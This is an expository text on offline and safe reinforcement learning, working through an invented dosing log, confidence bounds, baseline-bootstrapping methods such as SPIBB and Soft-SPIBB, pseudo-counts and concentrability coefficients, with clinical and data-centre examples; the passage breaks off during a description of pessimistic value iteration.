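# Coverage, Exploration Limits and Forbidden States in Learning from Logs and Simulators

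## Learning when a wrong trial does harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions. The program observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its choices to increase its total score over time. It usually learns by trial and error, trying many actions, including bad ones, and repeating those that turned out well. A bad action in a video game only forces a restart, but one in an intensive care ward can kill a patient. Researchers who want to use reinforcement learning in intensive care therefore let the program learn from records of what clinicians did, or from a simulation, and keep live trials few and narrow.

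Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for avoiding live trials. Collecting the data can be expensive, as with robots, and it can be dangerous, as with self-driving cars and patients. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while an algorithm converges, and that a vehicle's controller has to work from the outset. Industrial plants have a similar problem. A data centre might cool its servers with less electricity, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) warns that a program's exploration may overheat the servers and shut them down. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) points out that the risk in data centres is highest early in learning.

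### What takes the place of trial and error

One substitute is a fixed log, a set of records produced by other people's decisions, which the learner cannot add to. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used one in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors treat it with norepinephrine and can add a second drug, vasopressin, but no randomized trial has settled when to add it. The team took the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, divided each stay into hours, and computed a rule for starting vasopressin. In the records of 10,217 other patients, the rule recommended the drug in 87 per cent of cases, while clinicians had started it in 31 per cent. The team did not try the rule on any patient and wants randomized trials before doctors use it. Zhan and colleagues did run a policy learned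 from logs, using it to control cooling in a working data centre. In 2025 they reported energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent, which *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites.

A simulator lets the program make its mistakes on a model. For the tropical data centre, the engineers first recorded how a test facility behaved. They fitted models of the supply air's temperature and humidity, added a thermodynamic calculation of the cooling coils' power draw, and trained the program on these models before it controlled any real equipment. But Jiang and Xie (2025) observe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that accurate simulators of human psychology and biology are difficult to build, so in medicine or teaching the only available environment may be real patients or students, on whom nobody wants to experiment freely.

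Some live trials remain possible if people decide in advance what may vary. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial compares starting vasopressin when the other vasopressors reach a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute with waiting until they reach 0.4. Clinicians may depart from these thresholds for an individual patient. Because the investigators chose both thresholds from within current usual practice, the trial yields no evidence on strategies outside it. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a cooling controller that learned a simple linear model of a large commercial data centre from random variations kept within safe limits, and then planned with that model.

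### States, actions, policies and values

A *state* is the description of the situation used to make a decision. In the vasopressin study, it includes 14 features that change by the hour, such as vital signs and laboratory values. An *action* is one of the choices available in that state, here whether or not to start vasopressin. For sepsis, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions to choose from every four hours. The *reward*, r, is the number that scores the immediate result. In their study, it was zero until the end of the record, then positive if the patient survived and negative otherwise.

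A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for each state. "Start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.4" is a policy.

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. Kalimouttou and colleagues set γ at 0.99 with steps of one hour, so an outcome 120 hours away keeps about 30 per cent of its weight. At 0.95 it would keep 0.2 per cent. The choice affected their findings. At 0.99, following the rule was associated with lower odds of death (an odds ratio of 0.81), but at 0.95 the ratio was 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1 (no effect). Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, object that every value the study tried, down to 0.90, heavily favours the long term. That seems overstated for hourly steps, since at 0.90 an outcome one day away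 keeps only 8 per cent of its weight.

These pieces make up a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, the rewards, the discount factor, and the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the state holds only the current blood pressure, the process treats two patients with the same reading as the same patient, even if one is improving and the other is getting worse. Murray and colleagues raise this concern about the 14 features in the vasopressin study, which leave out trends and earlier treatment.

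The *value* V^π(s) is the total discounted reward to expect from state s onward under policy π. The *action value* Q^π(s,a) is the same total when the next action is a, whatever π would have chosen, and π takes over afterwards:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · Q^π(s,a)

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · V^π(s′)

For a patient in shock, V is the expected result under the ward's present habits, and Q(s, start) is the expected result if a doctor starts vasopressin this hour and the ward then returns to those habits. If the Q values were exact, choosing the action with the highest Q in every state would give a policy at least as good as π, but a learner with a log has only estimates of Q.

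The *logging policy*, often called the behaviour policy, is whatever chose the actions in the records, in this case the clinicians of five hospitals between 2012 and 2023. The *target policy* is the new rule that people want to evaluate before they use it. The *baseline policy* is the one in use now, which a cautious learner falls back on. In data centres, this is typically a set of hand-written rules that have worked for years. The baseline is often the logging policy too, but they differ if, for example, a hospital changed its protocol last year and its log was recorded under the old one.

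### The dosing log

In an invented example, a ward has treated 1,004 patients who all arrived in the same state s, each with one dose of a drug. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, and the case ends there, so Q(s,a) is the chance of recovery with dose a. We also assume that the clinicians' choice of dose did not depend on anything relevant that the state leaves out. Otherwise a dose reserved for the sickest patients would look worse than it is, a distortion known as confounding.

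| Dose | Times given, N(s,a) | Recoveries | Average reward | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 630 | 0.70 | 89.6% |
| B | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 10.0% |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.4% |
| D | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |

Under the logging policy, 709 of the 1,004 patients recovered, an average reward of 0.706. A program that ranks the doses by their average reward selects C and would then give it to every patient, although only four patients in the log received it. All four recovered, but this is weak evidence that C is better than A, because four out of four would still recover 24 per cent of the time if C had the same 0.70 chance of recovery as A. Confidence bounds, which widen as the count N(s,a) shrinks, quantify this uncertainty.

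Dose D has no average, because zero divided by zero is undefined. Any value the program has for D comes from a default the programmer chose or from a model's extrapolation from the other doses. The program never picks D if the default is 0, while a default of 1 makes D tie with C for first place.

When Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard algorithm on the records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the common treatments had poor average outcomes. The log had no data on similar patients left untreated, so the algorithm had no bad outcomes to count against minimal treatment.

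An obvious repair is to allow only actions that people have taken reasonably often. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, defend their dosing program on this ground. In 513 of its 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. Applied to the dosing log, a 5 per cent threshold would exclude C and D and select B, a sensible choice. But a percentage threshold doesn't guarantee many cases, since in a state with only 20 patients, 5 per cent is one patient.

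### Recorded, predictable, permitted

We can check whether the log contains an action often enough by counting. Whether a model can predict the action's effects depends on how the model was built and how uncertain its prediction is. People have to declare whether the action is allowed. These three questions are easy to confuse because their answers agree in the simplest cases. For example, a dose that nobody has given is often also one whose effects nobody can predict and that the hospital would not permit.

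Whether an action has been recorded, whether its result is predictable and whether it is allowed do not always coincide. Suppose a regulator bans dose A because it damages the kidneys. The recovery rate can still be predicted from the 900 records as well as before. Dose D may be well within the licensed range, so any doctor could prescribe it, even though there are no records of its use. In a data centre, a fan speed halfway between two that the operators use every day may be absent from the logs and still have a quite predictable result. Switching off every chiller in a heatwave may also be absent from the logs, and the operators forbid it because they can predict the result.

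A high count doesn't make up for missing measurements. If the dosing log holds no kidney tests, records of 100 patients on dose B can't show how it affects the kidneys. Counts also depend on how the states are defined. Gottesman and colleagues grouped their patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated each cluster as a state and learned a policy. They repeated the work four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatment choices, and with 200 clusters agreement fell to 14 per cent. Broad states have high counts because they mix patients who differ, but separating those patients leaves few records in each state.

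An uncertain prediction can be a reason to try an action, since there is something to learn, or a reason to stay near the logged behaviour, since something may go wrong. The controller in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) balances these two considerations. It makes several value estimates for the same action, called an ensemble, and measures their disagreement by the standard deviation. Agreement among the estimates does not make an action permissible. People must define the forbidden states before a shield can filter out actions with too high a risk of reaching them.

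### Safe results and safe learning

"Safe reinforcement learning" has two meanings. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) distinguishes *safe deployment*, in which the finished policy behaves safely but training may have broken the limits, from *safe exploration*, in which the limits hold throughout training. A widely used 2015 definition by García and Fernández, quoted in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018), covers safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so it fits either meaning. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) requires safety during both training and deployment.

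Suppose the ward tries dose D on 50 patients, ten of them suffer severe reactions, and the ward then settles on B for good. The final policy is safe, but learning it harmed ten patients. In a simulator the same trials would have harmed nobody, so only the final policy needs to be safe. Learning from a fixed log also harms nobody, but the policy's new choices are then first tried on patients when it is put into use. For example, if a hospital switched to the vasopressin rule, many patients whom its clinicians would have left on norepinephrine alone would also receive vasopressin.

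A program that learns on the real equipment needs the stricter kind of safety. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* requires the constraint to hold at all times in every episode, with the plant's proven rules as the reference. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) aims for zero violations throughout learning. It trains a model on logged data to predict how a safety measurement will change over one step, then changes each proposed action only as much as needed to stay within the limits. This protection depends on the model's predictions, which in turn depend on what the log contains.

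What the limit applies to also matters. A common formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, keeps a safety cost c separate from the task reward, as *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) explains. The learner maximizes E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d, where E is the expected value and d is the harm that people will accept. This limits an average, so it can be met even when a disaster occurs. A server room that spends 23 hours at 22 degrees and one hour at 40 has a mean temperature of 22.75 degrees, which is under a limit of 25, but its servers are ruined. Similarly, a ceiling of two severe reactions per hundred patients permits a policy that harms every member of a group making up one per cent of admissions.

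A ban on particular states requires the probability of ever entering them to be zero. The constrained formulation can express this with a cost of 1 for each entry and d set to 0. But when outcomes are partly random, this requirement may rule out every action, including the baseline's, and people then have to choose a small probability that they will tolerate. It is also impossible to prove from a log that the probability is zero. If dose A caused a fatal reaction in one patient in a thousand, the chance of seeing none in 900 patients would be about 41 per cent.

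## Visit counts and the changes they permit

Nine hundred records can't rule out a rare fatal reaction, but they are enough to estimate an average recovery rate quite closely. Statisticians often bound the error in such an estimate with an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. It applies to independent results that all lie between 0 and 1, such as recoveries recorded as 0 or 1, and assumes nothing else about their distribution.

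### From a count to an interval

Let Q be the true chance of recovery on some dose and Q̂ the average over the N patients who received it. Hoeffding showed that a single result X between 0 and 1 satisfies E[exp(λ(X − Q))] ≤ exp(λ²/8) for every λ. Because the patients are independent, the bound for the sum of their N deviations is exp(Nλ²/8). Markov's inequality limits the probability that a positive quantity reaches some level to its mean divided by that level. Together these give, for any λ above zero,

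P(Q̂ − Q ≥ w) ≤ exp(Nλ²/8 − λNw)

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4w, where it equals exp(−2Nw²). Errors in the other direction have the same bound, so the probability of an error of at least w either way is at most 2·exp(−2Nw²). Setting this equal to a tolerated error probability δ and solving for w gives the half-width of the interval:

w = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

At δ = 0.05 the logarithm is 3.69, and the dosing log gives these intervals:

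| Dose | N | Average | Half-width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.70 | 0.045 | 0.655 | 0.745 |
| B | 100 | 0.75 | 0.136 | 0.614 | 0.886 |
| C | 4 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1 |
| D | 0 | undefined | infinite | 0 | 1 |

Pessimism ranks actions by their lower bounds, so A comes first. The half-width is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so A, with nine times as many records as B, has an interval a third as wide. B would rank above A if 204 patients had received it and 75 per cent had still recovered. C would need 16 recoveries in 16 patients to do so.

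Each of these intervals has up to a 5 per cent chance of missing the true rate, so the chance that at least one of the three recorded doses' intervals misses could be as high as 15 per cent. Dividing δ by three limits that chance to 5 per cent and lowers the bounds to 0.648, 0.595 and 0.23. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) divides δ in this way among all state-action pairs, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) divides it among all the transitions in its model. The division lowers the bounds only slightly because they depend on the logarithm of δ. Hoeffding's bound is also rather loose for yes-or-no results. Exact binomial intervals have lower ends of about 0.67 for A and 0.65 for B, so A still ranks above B, but narrowly.

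The rule chooses A, but if the ward gave A to everyone, the estimated recovery rate would be 0.700, slightly below the 0.706 that the clinicians achieved with their mixture of doses. This can happen because the rule picks the dose with the best guaranteed rate and does not compare it with the ward's current practice.

### Copying the baseline where records are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) start from that comparison in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Their method, SPIBB, changes the baseline policy only where the log has enough records.

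1. Choose a threshold N∧ and collect every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ records. This collection is the *bootstrapped set*.
2. Build a model from the log. The estimated probability of moving from s to s′ after action a is N(s,a,s′)/N(s,a), and the estimated reward is the average recorded one.
3. Starting with the baseline, compute the action values Q of the current policy in this model.
4. In each state, give every action in the bootstrapped set exactly its baseline probability. Add up the baseline probabilities of the other actions and give the whole sum to whichever of them has the highest Q.
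5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

The ward has one state and one decision, so a single pass is enough. The baseline is the clinicians' own mixture of doses. With a threshold of 50, doses C and D fall into the bootstrapped set and keep their baseline probabilities, 0.4 per cent for C and zero for D. The other 99.6 per cent, which the baseline divides between A and B, all goes to B because it has the higher average.

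| Rule | A | B | C | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (baseline) | 89.6% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 0.706 |
| Highest average | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.000 |
| Highest lower bound | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.700 |
| SPIBB, threshold 50 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.751 |

The three rules disagree because they use the counts differently. Ranking by averages ignores the counts, so a dose given to four lucky patients ranks above one given to 900. The lower bound subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each dose's average, and B's penalty is 0.09 larger than A's, which is more than its lead of 0.05, so A ranks higher. SPIBB uses the count only to decide whether a dose is eligible. Once B has passed the threshold, its average from 100 records counts as much as A's from 900. That is generous to B, since if the two doses were equally good, chance would still put B this far ahead about one time in six.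 But a ward that waits for certainty may keep giving a slightly worse dose for years.

The resulting policy depends on the threshold. Any threshold from 5 to 100 gives the result above. Above 100, B joins the bootstrapped set and the policy doesn't change. At 4 or below, the procedure can choose C, and because C has a perfect average, every patient receives it.

Copying the baseline exactly also means keeping actions that look bad. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a state where four actions have estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and baseline probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the log has too few records of the actions valued 1 and 4. SPIBB leaves those two at 0.1 and 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.7 to the action valued 3. A variant treats the baseline probability of a rare action as a maximum, so the action valued 1 drops to zero and the one valued 3 rises to 0.8. The variant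 did better in most of their experiments, but their proof of safety does not cover it.

### What the guarantee is worth

Write ρ(π) for the value of policy π from the starting state in the real environment, and ρ̂(π) for its value in the model built from the log. For the policy that SPIBB produces, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ(π_baseline) − ζ

ζ = (4·V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ) ) − ( ρ̂(π_new) − ρ̂(π_baseline) )

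Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest absolute value a policy can have. The first term allows for errors in the model, and the second subtracts the improvement the model predicts. The logarithm belongs inside the square root, as in the proof in the paper's appendix. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) extends the method to states that the learner observes only in part, and restates the formula in the same form. The factor 2^|S| allows for an action that might lead to any state.

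Take 50 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and δ = 0.1. The logarithm is then 42.95, and 4/(1 − γ) is 80. For the first term to fall to a tenth of V_max, the threshold has to be

N∧ = 2 × 42.95 × (80 / 0.1)² ≈ 55 million

This is the number of visits needed for each pair that the algorithm may change. Galesloot and colleagues set the threshold at 3 in a test with 50 states, 4 actions and the same discount factor. They set it at 7 in another test, where a boat has to stay close to a waterfall without going over. With 50 states and a threshold of 7, the first term is about 280 times V_max. No two policies can differ in value by more than twice V_max, so a guarantee of this size rules nothing out. It would start to rule something out only at about 137,000 visits per pair.

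Better proofs lower the required visit count, but not enough. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) replaces each action that has many possible outcomes with a chain of two-way choices. This changes only the proof, not the algorithm. The required count then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of about linearly. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives the resulting formula. With the tolerated loss squared, as the derivation requires, the formula reduces the count from 55 million to about 19 million. The tightest bound cited in that paper reduces it to about 14 million.

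For the ward, using the intervals directly gives a much more useful bound than the theorem does. With one state, four doses, no later steps, δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 50, the theorem's ζ is about 1.88, which is useless for a recovery rate between 0 and 1. The intervals give a lower bound of 0.614 for B and an upper bound of 0.745 for A, with joint confidence of 95 per cent. SPIBB moves 89.6 per cent of the patients from A to B, so at worst the recovery rate falls by 0.896 × 0.131, or about 12 percentage points.

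The theorem explains why the method should help. The allowance for model error now depends on the threshold, which people choose, rather than on the rarest pair in the log, which often has no records. Quadrupling the threshold halves the allowance. However, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a policy computed with a threshold of 7, and the support for such a policy comes from experiments.

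Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares where a program's moves sometimes go in an unintended direction. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated logs and trained policies 100,000 times, then averaged the scores of the worst 1 per cent of runs. Ordinary learning, which optimizes in the estimated model without regard to counts, improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a very bad policy, sometimes even from a large log. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the log held only one or two examples of them, and the learner favoured these actions when their average results were misleadingly high. SPIBB scored at or above the baseline even in its worst runs, except that it fell slightly below at some low thresholds on logs of ten trajectories (complete attempts from start to finish).

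The theorem also assumes that the baseline produced the log. With a log from a random policy, SPIBB was no longer completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and there were at most 20 trajectories.

These results are hard to apply in a hospital. Researchers found good thresholds by trying many of them in simulated problems, where they could measure how well each resulting policy performed. Staff on a ward with only a log cannot measure this, and if they borrowed the threshold of 3, they would give dose C to every patient.

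### Safe compared with what

In safe policy improvement, a policy is "safe" if, with probability 1 − δ, it is no more than ζ worse than the baseline. Galesloot and colleagues point out that this assumes the baseline itself is safe. If the clinicians' habits harm one patient in fifty, a new policy that harms one in fifty can count as safe. SPIBB also keeps the baseline's probabilities for rare actions, so if dose C were poisonous, the new policy would still give it to one patient in 250. Galesloot and colleagues therefore combine SPIBB with a shield against forbidden states.

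The comparison also uses an average, so a small group can still do worse, and a side effect that the reward leaves out may become more common. *SNPL* (2025) addresses side effects by tracking several outcomes. Its algorithm computes a lower bound for each desired change in a guardrail outcome, keeps only the policies whose bounds are all above zero, and returns the one with the best estimated result. If none passes, it returns the baseline. A ward that required such proof of improvement would not change its dosing, because the lower bound on B's advantage over A is 0.614 − 0.745, or −0.13.

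### Smaller changes for weaker evidence

A threshold treats 49 records and 50 records as different in kind. Nadjahi and colleagues replace it with a limit on the total change in each state, weighted by uncertainty. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, searches among policies that satisfy

Σ_a e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_baseline(a|s)| ≤ ε

where e(s,a) is an error bound that shrinks as N(s,a) grows, and ε is a budget that people set. A well-recorded action can change a lot, a poorly recorded one only a little. SPIBB is the special case in which the error is infinite for rare pairs and ε/2 for all others.

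This rule produces yet another result on the dosing log. With δ = 0.05, the error bounds are about 0.11 for A, 0.32 for B and 1.59 for C. Moving a patient from A to C uses four times as much of the budget as moving one from A to B, but the budget goes to C because the estimated gain is six times as large (0.30 against 0.05). With ε = 0.1, C's share rises from 0.4 to 6.3 per cent of patients, and the accompanying theorem limits the loss to ε·V_max/(1 − γ), or ten percentage points in the ward. At ε = 2, a setting from the team's own benchmark, the budget would cover giving C to everyone, and the theorem would again exclude no possible loss.

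That theorem covers policies that improve on the baseline according to the baseline's own action values, which a single round of improvement ensures. For repeated rounds, Nadjahi and colleagues must also assume that uncertainty does not grow too fast from one step to the next under the baseline. This assumption involves the true transition probabilities, so a log alone can't confirm it. In random problems with 50 states and a strong baseline, their faster algorithm still beat SPIBB on average and in the worst 1 per cent of runs. It fell slightly below the baseline only when the baseline was nearly optimal and the log had fewer than 20 trajectories.

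### When nobody wrote the baseline down

SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities, but clinicians don't write theirs down. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates them from the log as N(s,a)/N(s), the share of visits to s in which people chose a. The ward's 89.6, 10.0 and 0.4 per cent are such estimates. In a state with no records, the method gives every action the same probability.

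The estimate adds a term to the permitted loss:

(2·R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3·|S|·|A| + 4·ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

R_max is the largest immediate reward, n is the number of trajectories, and the confidence falls by a further 2δ′. No choice of threshold reduces this term. Simão and colleagues explain that it is unavoidable, because without it one could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a safe improvement on that policy. The term depends on the number of trajectories because the steps within one trajectory are not independent, so a long record of a few patients is a poor guide to the usual practice of a whole ward. For 50 states, 4 actions and δ′ = 0.05, the term falls to a tenth of R_max/(1 − γ) only at about 122,000 trajectories.

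In practice, the loss in performance from estimating the baseline depended strongly on the size of the log. Simão and colleagues trained 1,000 policies per setting for a simulated helicopter and counted how often they beat the true baseline's average score. They estimated the baseline with both a neural network and approximate counts.

| Method | Baseline given to it | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
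|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | True | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB | Neural estimate | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| SPIBB | Count estimate | 51.4% | 93.0% |
| Soft-SPIBB | True | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Neural estimate | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Count estimate | 78.5% | 98.0% |

With the small log, SPIBB with an estimated baseline produced an improvement in only slightly more than half of runs. Ordinary deep Q-learning, which has no baseline to fall back on, produced one in 0.1 per cent of runs with the small log and 7.6 per cent with the large one.

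### Pooled counts and pseudo-counts

An algorithm can learn more from the same log when people already know something about the environment. Engelen and colleagues consider problems in which people know that several state-action pairs share the same probabilities, but not what those probabilities are. In a standard test problem called Frozen Lake, a program crosses an icy grid, and one slip probability governs its moves on many squares. Every recorded step on those squares is evidence about that probability, so the algorithm can add the counts together before it applies the threshold. The team also rejects an action, even with no data on it, if its best conceivable outcome is worse than the worst conceivable outcome of another action. In their 2025 experiments, these techniques increased data efficiency by several orders of magnitude. If the pooled pairs do not in fact share the same probabilities,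 the high count hides the difference between them.

With continuous measurements, counting breaks down altogether. If the state includes blood pressure, heart rate and lactate to one decimal place, hardly any two patients share a state, and nearly every count is 0 or 1. The simplest substitute is the distance to the nearest record with the same action, but a single close record then scores as well as a hundred. A *pseudo-count* adds up all the nearby records. Simão and colleagues compute it as

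Ñ(s,a) = Σ max( 0, 1 − ‖s − s_j‖ / d₀ )

where the sum runs over the records j in which someone chose action a, and d₀ is the distance beyond which a record no longer counts. Suppose three patients received dose B at blood pressures of 60, 63 and 71, and a new patient has 62. With d₀ = 5, the records contribute 0.6, 0.8 and 0, so the pseudo-count is 1.4. With d₀ = 10 it is 1.8. People have to choose d₀ and the units of each measurement, and so decide in effect how many heartbeats per minute are as important as one unit of lactate.

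Laroche and colleagues used the same kind of count, with d₀ fixed at 1, for a neural-network version of SPIBB on the helicopter task. This version beat the baseline on average at thresholds of 1 or more, and in the worst tenth of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. The proofs for finite state spaces do not extend to it.

Density models offer another route. Such a model assigns a probability to each state, and that probability rises when the model trains on one more copy of the state. If the model simply counted, a state seen N times in n records would have probability p = N/n before the extra copy and p′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1) after it. Solving these two equations for N gives

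N = p·(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

The same formula defines a pseudo-count for a model that stores no counts. If a state's probability rises from 0.010 to 0.012, its pseudo-count is about 4.9. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this approach to work on Atari games by Bellemare and colleagues, who used it to direct a program towards unfamiliar states. More recent methods use it to penalize unfamiliar actions instead.

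Some of these methods convert each state into a short binary code and count how often each code occurs. The accuracy of the counts depends on the function that produces the codes, since dissimilar states may share a code. Other methods divide the state space into a grid, but the number of cells becomes enormous when each state includes many measurements. Two nearly identical patients can also fall on opposite sides of a cell boundary, so neither adds to the other's count. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering* proposes codes that a neural network learns from the data and clusters that a state can partly belong to.

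Simão and colleagues doubt that pseudo-counts designed for exploration are reliable enough for pessimism. An exploring program that mistakes an unfamiliar state for a familiar one only misses a chance to learn. A pessimistic learner compares all the actions and picks the best, so a single pseudo-count that is too high can make it choose an action whose average overstates its value.

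## Coverage of a whole policy and what cannot be learned without it

In the dosing log, each case ends after one dose, so the ward can judge a dose from the records of patients who received it. Most treatment, however, goes on for days. If a hospital starts vasopressin earlier than its clinicians used to, patients may enter the next hour with different blood pressures and on different doses of norepinephrine, and the log may contain few patients in that condition. In that case, the hospital could have hundreds of records of early starts and still not know what to do an hour later.

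### Visit distributions and the concentrability coefficient

The *visit distribution* of a policy π gives the discounted share of its decisions that fall on each state-action pair:

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s and a_t = a, when π acts)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Write d^log(s,a) for the share of records that the logging process produces for the same pair. The *concentrability coefficient* is the largest ratio between the two:

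C_π = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a) / d^log(s,a)

It equals 1 if π produced the log and is infinite if π visits a pair that the logging process never produces. For a single decision and a policy that gives everyone the same dose, it is one divided by that dose's share of the log, which is about 1.1 for dose A, 10 for B, 251 for C and infinity for D.

The coefficient matters because a learner fits its value estimates to the log and then uses them under another policy. Let f be an estimate of Q^π. Its *Bellman error* at (s,a) is the gap between f(s,a) and the immediate reward plus the discounted average of f at the next state. The true Q^π has no such gap anywhere. Jiang and Xie show that the error in the estimated value of π equals the average Bellman error over the pairs that π visits, divided by 1 − γ. Fitting keeps the squared Bellman error small on average over the log. Since π visits no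 pair more than C_π times as often as the log does, the average squared error under π is at most C_π times as large. With n records and a set F of candidate functions, this gives

|ρ̂(π) − ρ(π)| ≲ (V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( C_π · ln(|F|/δ) / n )

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. A policy with a coefficient of 100 needs 100 times as many records as one with a coefficient of 1 for the same accuracy. The bound also requires *Bellman completeness*: if we take any function in F and compute reward plus discounted next value from it, the result must also be in F.

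### Ten correct moves in a row

Suppose a robot has to make ten correct moves in a row to reach its charging station. At each step it chooses between two moves, and the wrong one ends the attempt. The logging policy chooses by tossing a coin, and the target policy always chooses correctly. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) compares the two policies' visits separately at each step and takes the largest ratio.

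| Step | Logged attempts with the correct move at this step | Same share under the target policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | all | 2 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | all | 32 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | all | 1,024 |

A log of 1,000 attempts has a 38 per cent chance of containing no complete success. The engineers would need 102,400 attempts to expect 100 records of the tenth correct move.

Now change the task so that a wrong move only forfeits a tenth of the reward and the robot goes on to the next step anyway. The logging policy tosses the same coin, but half of all attempts now contain the correct move at step 10, and the coefficient is 2. The probabilities in the logging policy therefore do not determine the coefficient, which also depends on where each action leads. (Importance weights, which compare whole sequences of actions, reach 1,024 in both tasks.)

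### Covering every policy or only one

A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value can choose badly because of an error in any one estimate. A poor policy with few records can get the highest estimate by chance, as dose C did. The learner's guarantee therefore depends on the largest C_π over all candidate policies, so the data must cover every one of them, a requirement called *all-policy coverage*.

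In some environments, no log of reasonable size can meet this requirement. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of moves leads to its own end state. With two possible moves at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 end states. Their shares of the log cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one has a share of 1/1,024 or less, and the policy that leads to it has a coefficient of at least 1,024. With four moves, the figure is over a million. Choosing each move with equal probability is already the best way to collect data in such a tree. But if the transition probabilities depend on the state and action only through d hidden features, some data distribution keeps every coefficient below d times the number of actions, although nobody may know how to collect data from it.

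*Single-policy coverage* asks only that the log cover one good policy. Pessimism makes this enough, and with a single decision the proof takes one line. Let L(a) be the lower bound for dose a and â the dose with the highest lower bound. If the bounds hold, then Q(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a), so

Q(a) − Q(â) ≤ Q(a) − L(a)

The chosen dose is worse than dose a by at most the width of a's own interval, however uncertain the other doses are. In the dosing log, it is at most 0.09 worse than A and at most 0.27 worse than B.

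### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang extended this argument to many steps, in an algorithm that Jiang and Xie set out as follows.

1. Give everything after the last step a value of zero.
2. Go back one step. From the log, fit a prediction of r + γ · max_a′ Q⁻(s′,a′), where Q⁻ is the cautious value from the step after.
3. Subtract a penalty b(s,a), large enough that the correct answer lies within b of the prediction with high probability. The result is Q⁻ for this step.
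4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the start. At each step, the policy takes the action with the highest Q⁻.

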